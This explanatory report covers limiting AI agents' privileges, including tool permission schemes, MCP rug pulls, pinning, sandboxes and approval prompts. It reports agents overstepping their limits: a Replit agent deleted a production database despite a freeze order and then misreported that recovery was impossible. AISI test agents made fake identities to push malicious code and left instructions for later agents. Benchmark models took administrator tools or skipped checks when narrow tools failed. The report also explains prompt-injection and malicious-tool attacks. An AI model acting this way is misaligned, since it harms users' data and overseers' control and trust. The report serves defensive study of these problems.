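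AgenTRIM limits the tools that an agent can see at each step. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) developed a related method that hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised its use. An agent summarising an email would not see the tool for sending one. If the task requires sending, the tool appears only after the system has confirmed the recipient. The method prevented all unauthorised high-risk calls in their own benchmark. The protection failed when they let text in an email mark the recipient as confirmed, because an attacker could then authorise the tool.

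### Elastic least privilege

Progent and CaMeL try to work out what each task needs and refuse everything else. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, a system of temporary, owner-limited permissions for agents whose needs are hard to predict. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, and every extension has a price that the agent can see before it chooses an action. A fixed limit, called the ceiling, forbids some combinations at any price.

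In their example, permission to read a resource has a power of 1, permission to write to it has a power of 3, and administrator rights have a power of 9. The more powerful a permission is, the shorter the time for which an agent can hold it. Reading can last up to 60 minutes and writing up to 20. The price per minute is:

price = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here each w is the power of one extra permission, and h is a surcharge that starts at 1 and grows if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The main one contains the three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two (untrusted input, private data and outside effects). If φ is the share of these properties that the session has already acquired or would acquire with the new permission, then:

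s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

| Risky properties | φ | Multiplier | Price of reading | Price of reading and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Three | 1 | Infinite | Refused | Refused |

An agent that has read public bug reports has one risky property, so reading the project's code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public code adds a second risky property, which doubles the multiplier on every permission the agent holds and raises the total to 12 units a minute. The agent draws these units from a budget that holds 600 and refills at 5 a minute. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions.

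Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack in which a hidden instruction made an agent request access to another private repository every minute. The surcharge raised the total price from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, which limited the agent to eight repositories. The owner received one question about the other 22, at a time when the agent was supposed to be summarizing bug reports. The ceiling blocked the agent's attempt to publish the private code. It also blocked an attempt made after the agent had lost its access, because what the session had already read still counted.

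The same ceiling would block paying the water bill. An inbox contains both private messages and text from strangers, so reading it gives the session two of the three properties, and sending money adds the third. As with moving private code into a public repository, the user would have to approve an exception or have a trusted program pass the amount to a separate session. Progent can allow the payment without either step, but it relies on a model to write a suitable payment rule.

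Nobody has tested the full scheme beyond that illustrative simulation, and a real agent might ignore the prices. In the experiment that showed models each tool's privilege level, Parkinson and colleagues tested one element of the scheme, without enforcing anything. A note in the same format about each tool's response time did not reduce over-privileged choices, so the models were responding to the information about privilege. The researchers did not test whether a limited budget changes an agent's behaviour further.

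Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the price multiplier and the surcharge add no guarantee of their own. The ceiling prevents the forbidden combinations, and the budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold and for how long. But an agent can leak a document within seconds, long before its budget runs out, and an attacker can waste the budget to stop the agent from doing its real work. If the ceiling provides most of the protection, an owner could get much of the benefit from that rule alone, without prices.

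### What rules outside the model cannot stop

A rule can allow a harmful action. If the rules permit payments of up to $100 to the water company and the attacker changes the water bill from $80 to $95, the payment goes through. The excluded hotel attacks are similar, since the user wanted to book a hotel. Progent also checks only tool requests, so it cannot prevent hostile text from distorting a summary that the user then acts on. Iyer and Babu list the same weakness in their own method, which does not stop an agent from misusing a tool after a legitimate authorisation or giving it bad arguments.

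Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. Progent enforced its rent policy exactly as the model had written it, but the policy would have accepted a rent of 12,000. Labels can also be wrong, and elastic least privilege depends on someone having correctly labeled which tools can send information out. If a tool that loads web pages lacks that label, the ceiling will not account for it, even though an attacker could use the tool to leak data through a web address.

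Several permitted actions can also add up to one that nobody would have approved. A limit of $100 per payment allows ten payments of $90, because Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of a single request. The model could remove the payment rule after the first payment, but Progent is designed to skip rule updates after actions that bring in no new information, such as sending an email. A running total kept by the bank or the payment tool would stop this attack, but it would not help when the steps are of different kinds, such as reading a customer list, saving it in a shared folder and inviting a stranger to that folder.

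Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. SEAgent's rules about paths and the ceiling in elastic least privilege partly address this, but they catch only combinations that someone thought to forbid. The problem grows when agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes how permissions that look harmless one at a time can combine across agents that write to and read from the same resources. It proposes an analysis to find such combinations before the agents run. The analysis treats every possible route of influence as a risk, even if no agent would ever use it, so engineers would still have to decide which routes matter.

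All these rules also assume that a tool does what its name and description suggest. Ji and colleagues state that their design depends on this and trusts whoever supplies the tools. A rule that allows "send_money" only for the water company's account gives no protection if the supplier has changed the code behind that name.

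## Tools that can change after they are approved: the Model Context Protocol

A supplier can change an agent's tool after the user has approved it, often without changing anything on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets a running agent fetch its list of tools from a server. The list is therefore dynamic configuration, and much of it goes straight into the model's input.

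### How an agent gets its tools

An agent's software includes an MCP client, which connects to each server. The specification page Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange:

1. The client sends the server a "tools/list" request.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts.
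3. The model reads the definitions and chooses a tool.
4. The client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

For the assistant that pays the water bill, one definition might be:

```
{
  "name": "send_money",
  "description": "Send money to a saved payee",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": {"type": "string"},
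      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    }
  }
}
```

The definition does not include the tool's code, which stays on the supplier's server or, for a local tool, in a package on the user's machine. A supplier can change the definition, the code or both.

The specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that supports change notices should send one to clients that have asked for them, but the notice only reports that the list has changed. The client then has to fetch the new list, and nothing requires it to ask the user for approval again. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that clients have no built-in way to detect that a definition has changed since the user approved it.

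Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper. Weeks after the user approves it, the supplier alters the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads the matching files. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the user gets no new approval request.

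A changed tool description can cause harm even if the agent never calls the tool, because hidden instructions in the description can lead the model to misuse other tools. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* and found that five did not check descriptions for such instructions. Some clients asked the user to approve each call but showed long arguments in full only if the user scrolled sideways, so the user could approve a call that sent out stolen data without seeing that data.

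### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 a local MCP server began copying its users' emails to an outsider. The package, postmark-mcp, was on npm, the public index for JavaScript software, and appeared to come from the email delivery service Postmark, which says it had no connection with it. An impostor had published 15 harmless versions to build trust, then released version 1.0.16, which secretly added an outside recipient to every email an agent sent. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the exposed messages included password reset links.

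The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the malicious update to 17 September and reports about 1,500 downloads a week. Paubox reports 1,643 total downloads before npm removed the package. Neither figure measures how many people sent email through the malicious version.

The theft needed only the permissions of an ordinary email tool, which has to handle each message and send it to someone. A firewall that let the package contact only Postmark would probably not have helped, because the copies could leave through Postmark. Limiting the permitted recipients could have blocked the copies, but that only suits agents that write to a known group of people.

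OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe for as long as they kept it.

### How often registry records change

MCP's official registry is a public catalogue of servers. Each record includes a version number and a description of at most 100 characters. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 observations of the registry over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. In that time, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers, and 19,099 different servers appeared in it at some point.

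Bharti detected changes by computing a hash of each record and another of its description. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code.

About three-quarters of the servers had records that never changed, while the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of records had changed in some way, but only 3.3% had a new description.

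The median rate of change was 1.47% of records a day. Compounding that rate (1.465% before rounding) over 30 days gives a much higher figure than the one Bharti measured:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 0.358, or 35.8%

This calculation assumes that every server is equally likely to change each day, regardless of its history. Suppose a registry has 100 servers, and one server's record changes every day and the other 99 never change. The daily rate is 1%, so compounding gives 26% of servers changed after 30 days, when the true figure is 1%. The real registry had a milder version of this pattern, with 15,805 changes across 4,652 servers.

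| Period | Records changed, by compounding | Records changed, measured | Descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 89-day measurements are the least certain because they cover only servers that were in the registry near the start, when it was much smaller.

These figures describe registry records, not the live tool lists that agents receive. A supplier can rewrite every tool description on a server, or all its code, without changing its registry record. Bharti therefore warns against treating the unchanged three-quarters as safe. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of the 464 live servers confirmed in one survey had disappeared by the next, three days later.

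The study also tested whether auditors could save effort by rechecking only the servers that had changed most often. Rechecking 5% of servers this way would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Roughly half of all description changes were on servers that joined after the auditors would have made their list. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which happened about 39 times a day across the registry, and checking the whole registry at regular intervals.

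### Pinning a definition

The owner of an agent can apply the same check, called pinning, to live tools. When someone approves a tool, the software stores a hash of its definition. It later fetches the definition again and recomputes the hash. If the hash has changed, the software blocks the tool until someone approves the new definition. The free program mcpseal runs between the client and the server to check these hashes, which it keeps in a file that developers store with their code.

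The hash should cover the tool's whole definition. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that the input schema can contain descriptions of individual arguments, which the model also reads. A hash of only the main description would miss an instruction hidden in an argument's description.

Pinning a definition does not reveal a change in the server's code. If the supplier of "send_money" adds a hidden fee to every payment but leaves the definition alone, the hash still matches. The hash would probably have matched for postmark-mcp too, because the package could add a recipient without changing anything the model reads. Fixing the version of a local package stops such changes if the installer also checks a hash of the package's code. Customers of a remote server cannot fix the version this way, because the supplier chooses which code runs.

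Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter system, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). The supplier gives each tool definition a version number and signs it with a private key. The client checks the signature with the supplier's public key, so an impostor who copies a tool's name and description cannot pass it off as the original. The signed definition also lists the permissions the tool needs, and the user must approve any new version.

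ETDI definitions can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests its underlying service accepts. This catches some changes that a plain pin would miss, but the code can still change while the contract stays the same. The wallpaper tool, for example, could start uploading documents without accepting any new kind of request. To detect this, a client would need to verify which code the server is running, and ETDI provides no way to do that.

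| Change after approval | Pinned definition | Pinned package version (local tools only) | ETDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions in the description | Detected | Prevented, if the text is part of the package | Detected |
| New argument in the input schema | Detected | Prevented, if the schema is part of the package | Detected |
| New code with the same definition | Missed | Prevented | Missed, unless the API contract also changes |

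None of these methods helps if the tool was malicious when the user approved it. A signature shows who published a definition but not whether it is safe. LiteLLM's own release process, for example, signed the malicious October 2026 version. The postmark-mcp impostor could have signed every version too. ETDI would have exposed the impersonation only if users' clients had required Postmark's key.

Permissions can limit the damage from code changes that pinning misses. If a sandbox gives the wallpaper tool access only to the internet and the wallpaper setting, the tool's new code cannot open the user's documents.

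ETDI also depends on suppliers managing keys and on client developers building the checks. Plain pinning needs no help from the supplier, so a team can start using it immediately.

### Why tools need to change

A team that never updates its tools leaves their security flaws unfixed. Padilla tested 414 live MCP servers and found 68 vulnerabilities, including ways to send commands to a server's database. Shen and colleagues describe a client-side flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects clients to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer, and it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. Anyone who had pinned a vulnerable version and ignored updates would have remained exposed.

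Pinning tool definitions hinders repairs less than pinning versions does. The supplier of a remote server can usually fix a database flaw without changing the tool's description, so customers get the repair and the hash still matches. The hash also still matches if someone adds malicious code without changing the description.

Large tool collections create a different need for change. In the announcement of MCP's latest version, Model Context Protocol (2026), a Microsoft executive describes growing from dozens of integrations to thousands. At 200 tokens per definition, 5,000 tools would fill a million tokens of the model's input before the user asked anything. An agent with access to that many tools has to search for the few that suit the task.

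An agent can search for tools without being given access to unreviewed ones. A company can build a catalogue of approved tool definitions, store their hashes and let the agent search only that catalogue. The agent then can't use a supplier's new tools until the company has approved them. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists agents calling new tools on their own at runtime among the protocol's risks, so this delay is probably worth accepting for most companies.

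### Reviewed and automatic updates

Automatic updates deliver security fixes and malicious releases equally fast. Reviewing each update delays both, so the better choice depends on how quickly other people discover a bad release and how quickly attackers exploit an old flaw.

OSV published its record of postmark-mcp on 26 September 2025, nine days after the malicious version appeared. A company that waited two weeks before installing routine updates would have avoided that version. For the malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026, waiting one day would have been enough. But two weeks is too long to leave a known flaw unpatched on a publicly accessible server, so urgent security fixes need a faster review.

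*Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, from trackr.live, reports that most alerts from pinning come from ordinary updates, such as a new version that rewords three descriptions. It recommends sending changes with a new version number to an approval queue instead of the security team. This is sensible as long as someone reads the queue carefully, because postmark-mcp's malicious update also had a new version number.

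If a company used 50 servers that changed at the rate measured in the registry study, about six would have a new record within 30 days, and one or two would have a new description. Live tool lists may change more often. Even so, reviewing changes on this scale is much easier than approving every tool call, which people soon do without reading.

For a local server, a company can reasonably pin both the package and its tool definitions, delay routine updates, and review security fixes as soon as they appear. It can let tool removals go through automatically. With a remote server, the company can review the definitions but has to accept whatever code the supplier runs, so it should give that server a narrower credential. It could control updates to sensitive tools by running them itself, but it would then have to install the fixes too.

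### The specification of 28 July 2026

MCP's maintainers released a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list can no longer vary from one connection to another. The list can still depend on the caller's credential, so a server can hide tools that the caller has no permission to use. This supports least privilege, but a reviewer has to sign in with the agent's permissions to see the agent's tool list.

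Servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, which makes the lists easier to store and compare. They must also state how long a client may treat a list as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that reusing a stored list avoids a delay at startup when there are many tools.

Storing a tool list for five minutes does not pin it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes the storage time as a hint and allows the server to change its tools sooner. When the time runs out, the client fetches the list again and can accept changes without comparing them with what the user approved. A server can also mark a list as public, which lets a gateway share one stored copy among all users. If the operator mistakenly does this with a list that depends on the user's permissions,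 one user may see tools meant for another.

Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the rest of the message. Input schemas can now refer to definitions stored elsewhere, but the Agentic AI Foundation says clients should not fetch these from the network automatically. Otherwise a supplier could change them while the pinned tool definition stayed the same.

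The new version did not add pinning. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design record for software that monitors MCP traffic, describes a proposal to build hash checks into the protocol. The proposal was still open on 1 May, and the July list of changes does not include it.

Authorisation is still optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, the standard that Drift used to connect to its customers' accounts. The new version fixes a weakness in the sign-in process for clients that do use OAuth. After a user approves access, an authorisation server sends the client a code to exchange for a token, and a malicious server could trick the client into sending it a code issued by another server. Clients must now check the sender's identity, if the response includes it, before they use the code. They must also never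 use one authorisation server's credentials with another.

Under the specification, clients should request only the scopes they need. But if the server doesn't name the scopes for a request, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list, so least privilege depends on the operator keeping that list short. When a later task needs more access, the client requests a new token that combines its earlier scopes with the new ones. This saves the user from approving the same access twice, but an agent that once needed to change a file may still be able to change files when its next task is only to read them.

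## Agents that did damage with access they had been given

Broad permissions can lead to damage even when nobody is attacking. Agents working on tasks set by their own users reportedly used real access in ways nobody wanted at Replit in July 2025, at Amazon that December and in British government tests in July 2026. All three organisations have confirmed that something went wrong, although Amazon denies that AI caused its interruption.

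### Replit's shared database

Replit lets people build applications by describing them to a coding agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building one when the agent deleted the application's production database, which held its live data. SaaStr lists 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles among the losses. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

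The agent was doing development work, which needed only a database of test records. But according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and the live application. The agent's permission to change test data therefore also let it delete real data.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order in eleven all-caps warnings. The freeze existed only in those instructions, and SaaStr says that Replit's design offered no way to enforce it. Instructions can make a model less likely to take an action, but they don't reduce its effective authority.

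After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Heise adds that the application was a demonstration, though the deleted data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The agent had lacked access to Replit's backup documentation, which Replit has since provided. This added access is consistent with least privilege, because an agent that advises on recovery needs to read the recovery instructions.

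Replit also separated the databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can change the development database but can access production data only through a read-only copy. Changes to table structure reach the production database when the user publishes the application and approves the changes.

That approval can still destroy data. For example, if the user renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing deletes the column's contents. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try them on a copy first. According to the documentation, some older applications may still share one database. Users can also connect applications to outside databases that Replit does not manage, but they have to restrict the credentials for those databases themselves.

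### Amazon's dispute over the Kiro agent

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that shows customers what they are spending, was interrupted. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* says that, in the newspaper's account, Kiro decided to delete an environment and recreate it.

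Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, another secondhand report, says Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer supervising it. Those permissions were broader than Amazon intended, so the deletion went ahead without the usual approval from several people. Amazon has not confirmed this sequence of events.

Amazon confirms the interruption but blames "misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon now requires peer review for production access. The company gave a similar explanation for separate outages of its shopping site, saying that only one involved AI tools and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it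 should have.

Amazon is probably right that a correctly configured role would have prevented the interruption, which is the standard argument for least privilege. But the agent may still have made a difference. An engineer can hold excessive rights for years without using them, partly because most engineers would hesitate before deleting a working environment. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro received the engineer's rights and used them to delete such an environment. Amazon has not published what the task was, so outsiders cannot tell how much access the task needed or whether a person would have made the same choice.

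### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking agents to solve a hacking challenge on them. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

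According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models behave this way, because the runs influenced one another. Most of the actions came from one agent's long effort. An agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but the agents could still reach each other through the open internet.

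In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though it says several attempts nearly succeeded and failed only because people were careful. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor network, and stopped every run within an hour.

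No agent broke out of its sandbox. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, meaning an agent stays within its technical limits but goes far beyond its task. He contrasts it with containment failures, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models left their test environment. A stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI, but the sandbox at AISI had an internet connection by design.

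The task required downloading files, but not posting messages or submitting code. An allowlist of websites might not have been narrow enough, because GitHub hosts useful tools but also accepts code from strangers. AISI could have supplied the tools from a local copy, but the tests would have been less realistic. A human attacker can use the whole internet, and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the same conditions.

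AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to these simulated networks. Staff will have to justify internet access each time, and new monitoring will be able to block actions while a test is running. AISI will also check that tasks are solvable, because in some runs an error in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so these errors explain only part of the behavior.

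### What agents do when a narrow tool fails

In several of these cases, the agent met an obstacle before it did damage. SaaStr says that Replit's agent ran its destructive commands after database queries returned no results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a sign-in error and began searching the user's files for other credentials.

ToolPrivBench, a set of simulated tasks that Yang and colleagues published in June 2026, reproduces this situation by making narrow tools return temporary errors. GPT-5.2 rarely started with a broad tool but switched to one more often as narrow tools failed. A model that chooses narrow tools when they work may therefore still need enforced limits in case they fail.

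To make sure the broad tools were never necessary, the researchers had two models judge whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then removed doubtful tasks. The tasks cover five kinds of excess privilege, and the table shows how often four of the models chose each kind too early.

| Kind of excess privilege | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
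| Higher authority, such as administrator rights | 83.5% | 42.4% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Bypassing a safety check | 87.1% | 45.7% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Exposing more data | 54.5% | 31.3% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Access or effects that last longer | 49.5% | 27.5% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Affecting more users or systems | 37.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most models tend to choose administrator rights and skip checks. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet instead most often chose tools whose access or effects last too long. People can easily overlook this excess because the task finishes normally and the leftover access does no immediate harm. Credentials that expire automatically would limit it.

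These rates do not describe today's models, because newer versions have replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026, and Anthropic had released Sonnet 5.5 by October. The AISI incident suggests that newer models can still go beyond their task, but it is weak evidence about routine office work because it involved a difficult hacking challenge with safety filters off.

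In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues used the same tasks to test whether agents choose tools better when they can see each tool's privilege. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. A narrow tool makes the change through the personnel system, which checks it, notifies people and keeps a record. A broad tool writes directly to the employee database and skips those steps. The researchers added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" for the narrow tool and "administer, cost 8/10" for the broad one.

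In most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool. The usual score doesn't reflect this delay because it excludes anything the agent does after trying every narrow tool, even though a second attempt at any of them would have worked. With the best combination of labels and instructions, the agent still used a broad tool or failed to finish in almost half of the tasks.

Labels also have to be accurate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted them for 3,264 tools. An independent person rated 150 of those tools and gave 82% of them the same privilege class. Most of the other ratings classed the tool as more powerful than the draft label did. A company would have to get its labels from someone it trusts, because a tool's supplier could understate what the tool can do.

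### Approval prompts and sandboxes

A company can make the agent ask a person before it acts, rather than leave the decision to the agent. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, up from Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention.

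Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful, or tool output, which might contain an attacker's text. The results below all come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
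|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11.0% |
| Auto mode, in an earlier test | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode, in an earlier test | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would hardly have helped. Auto mode alone missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so together they would have missed 110.

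The 17% figure is the most relevant to agents that cause damage without an attacker, but it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the same tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

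Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A fixed rule against granting administrator roles would also have blocked it, without depending on a model's judgement.

A sandbox sets such limits before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the project folder and contact only approved servers. The agent can work freely within those limits and must ask before going beyond them. Both limits are needed, because an agent with open network access could send out private files, while one that can change any file could remove the network restriction.

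The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. At that rate, a session that used to produce 50 prompts would produce eight, which people may read more carefully. In the web version, Anthropic also keeps the user's GitHub credential outside the sandbox. A separate program checks that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch before attaching the credential.

Sandboxes take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and they can leave gaps. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools or MCP servers, which run directly on the user's machine. Any permitted network connection can still leak data that the agent can read.

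A sandbox would not have protected Lemkin's data if its approved connections had included the live database. A prompt asking him to approve the deletion might have, because he was already trying to stop all changes. Approval prompts seem to work best when they are rare and concern something the user cares about. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual actions, although many of the rejected plans were probably unsatisfactory rather than dangerous.

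It therefore makes sense to use a sandbox for routine work and save human approval for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic says it has put the most engineering effort into containment, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Amazon's peer review follows the same reasoning and has the advantage of a second person who has not been approving the agent's other requests.

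### Official guidance and common practice

Recent guidance recommends limiting agents through controls outside the model. AISI advises other evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its task and to limit in advance what it could do. Bhushan reports that an August 2026 analysis by NIST, the US standards agency, favours short-lived credentials that work only with a named service. Bhushan also describes the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, which defines points at which other software can check an agent's actions while it runs.

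Bhushan advises reducing authority each time one program passes work to another, and logging the person, the agent and the running program separately. If Kiro did inherit an engineer's role, Amazon's systems would have given it the same rights as that engineer. Amazon could have given the agent fewer rights if it had a separate identity.

Parkinson and colleagues note that industry guidance also recommends giving each agent its own identity with a specific scope. They consider this hard for general-purpose agents, whose needs change from task to task. It is easier for an agent with one job. Replit, for example, could forbid its agent to change production data because building an application rarely requires it.

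Many companies have given agents more freedom before setting such limits. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organisation now lets AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place. Eighty-four percent said they knew how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could audit every action an agent takes.

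About a quarter of respondents said that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that one had accessed data it should not have or started an unapproved action. Most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do as one of their two main controls for AI, which ranked it last among the options.

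Zorz interprets the results with help from Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems and so benefits from concern about this problem. Nandakumara says companies find it hard to define a new agent's permissions and don't want to disrupt useful work, so they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."
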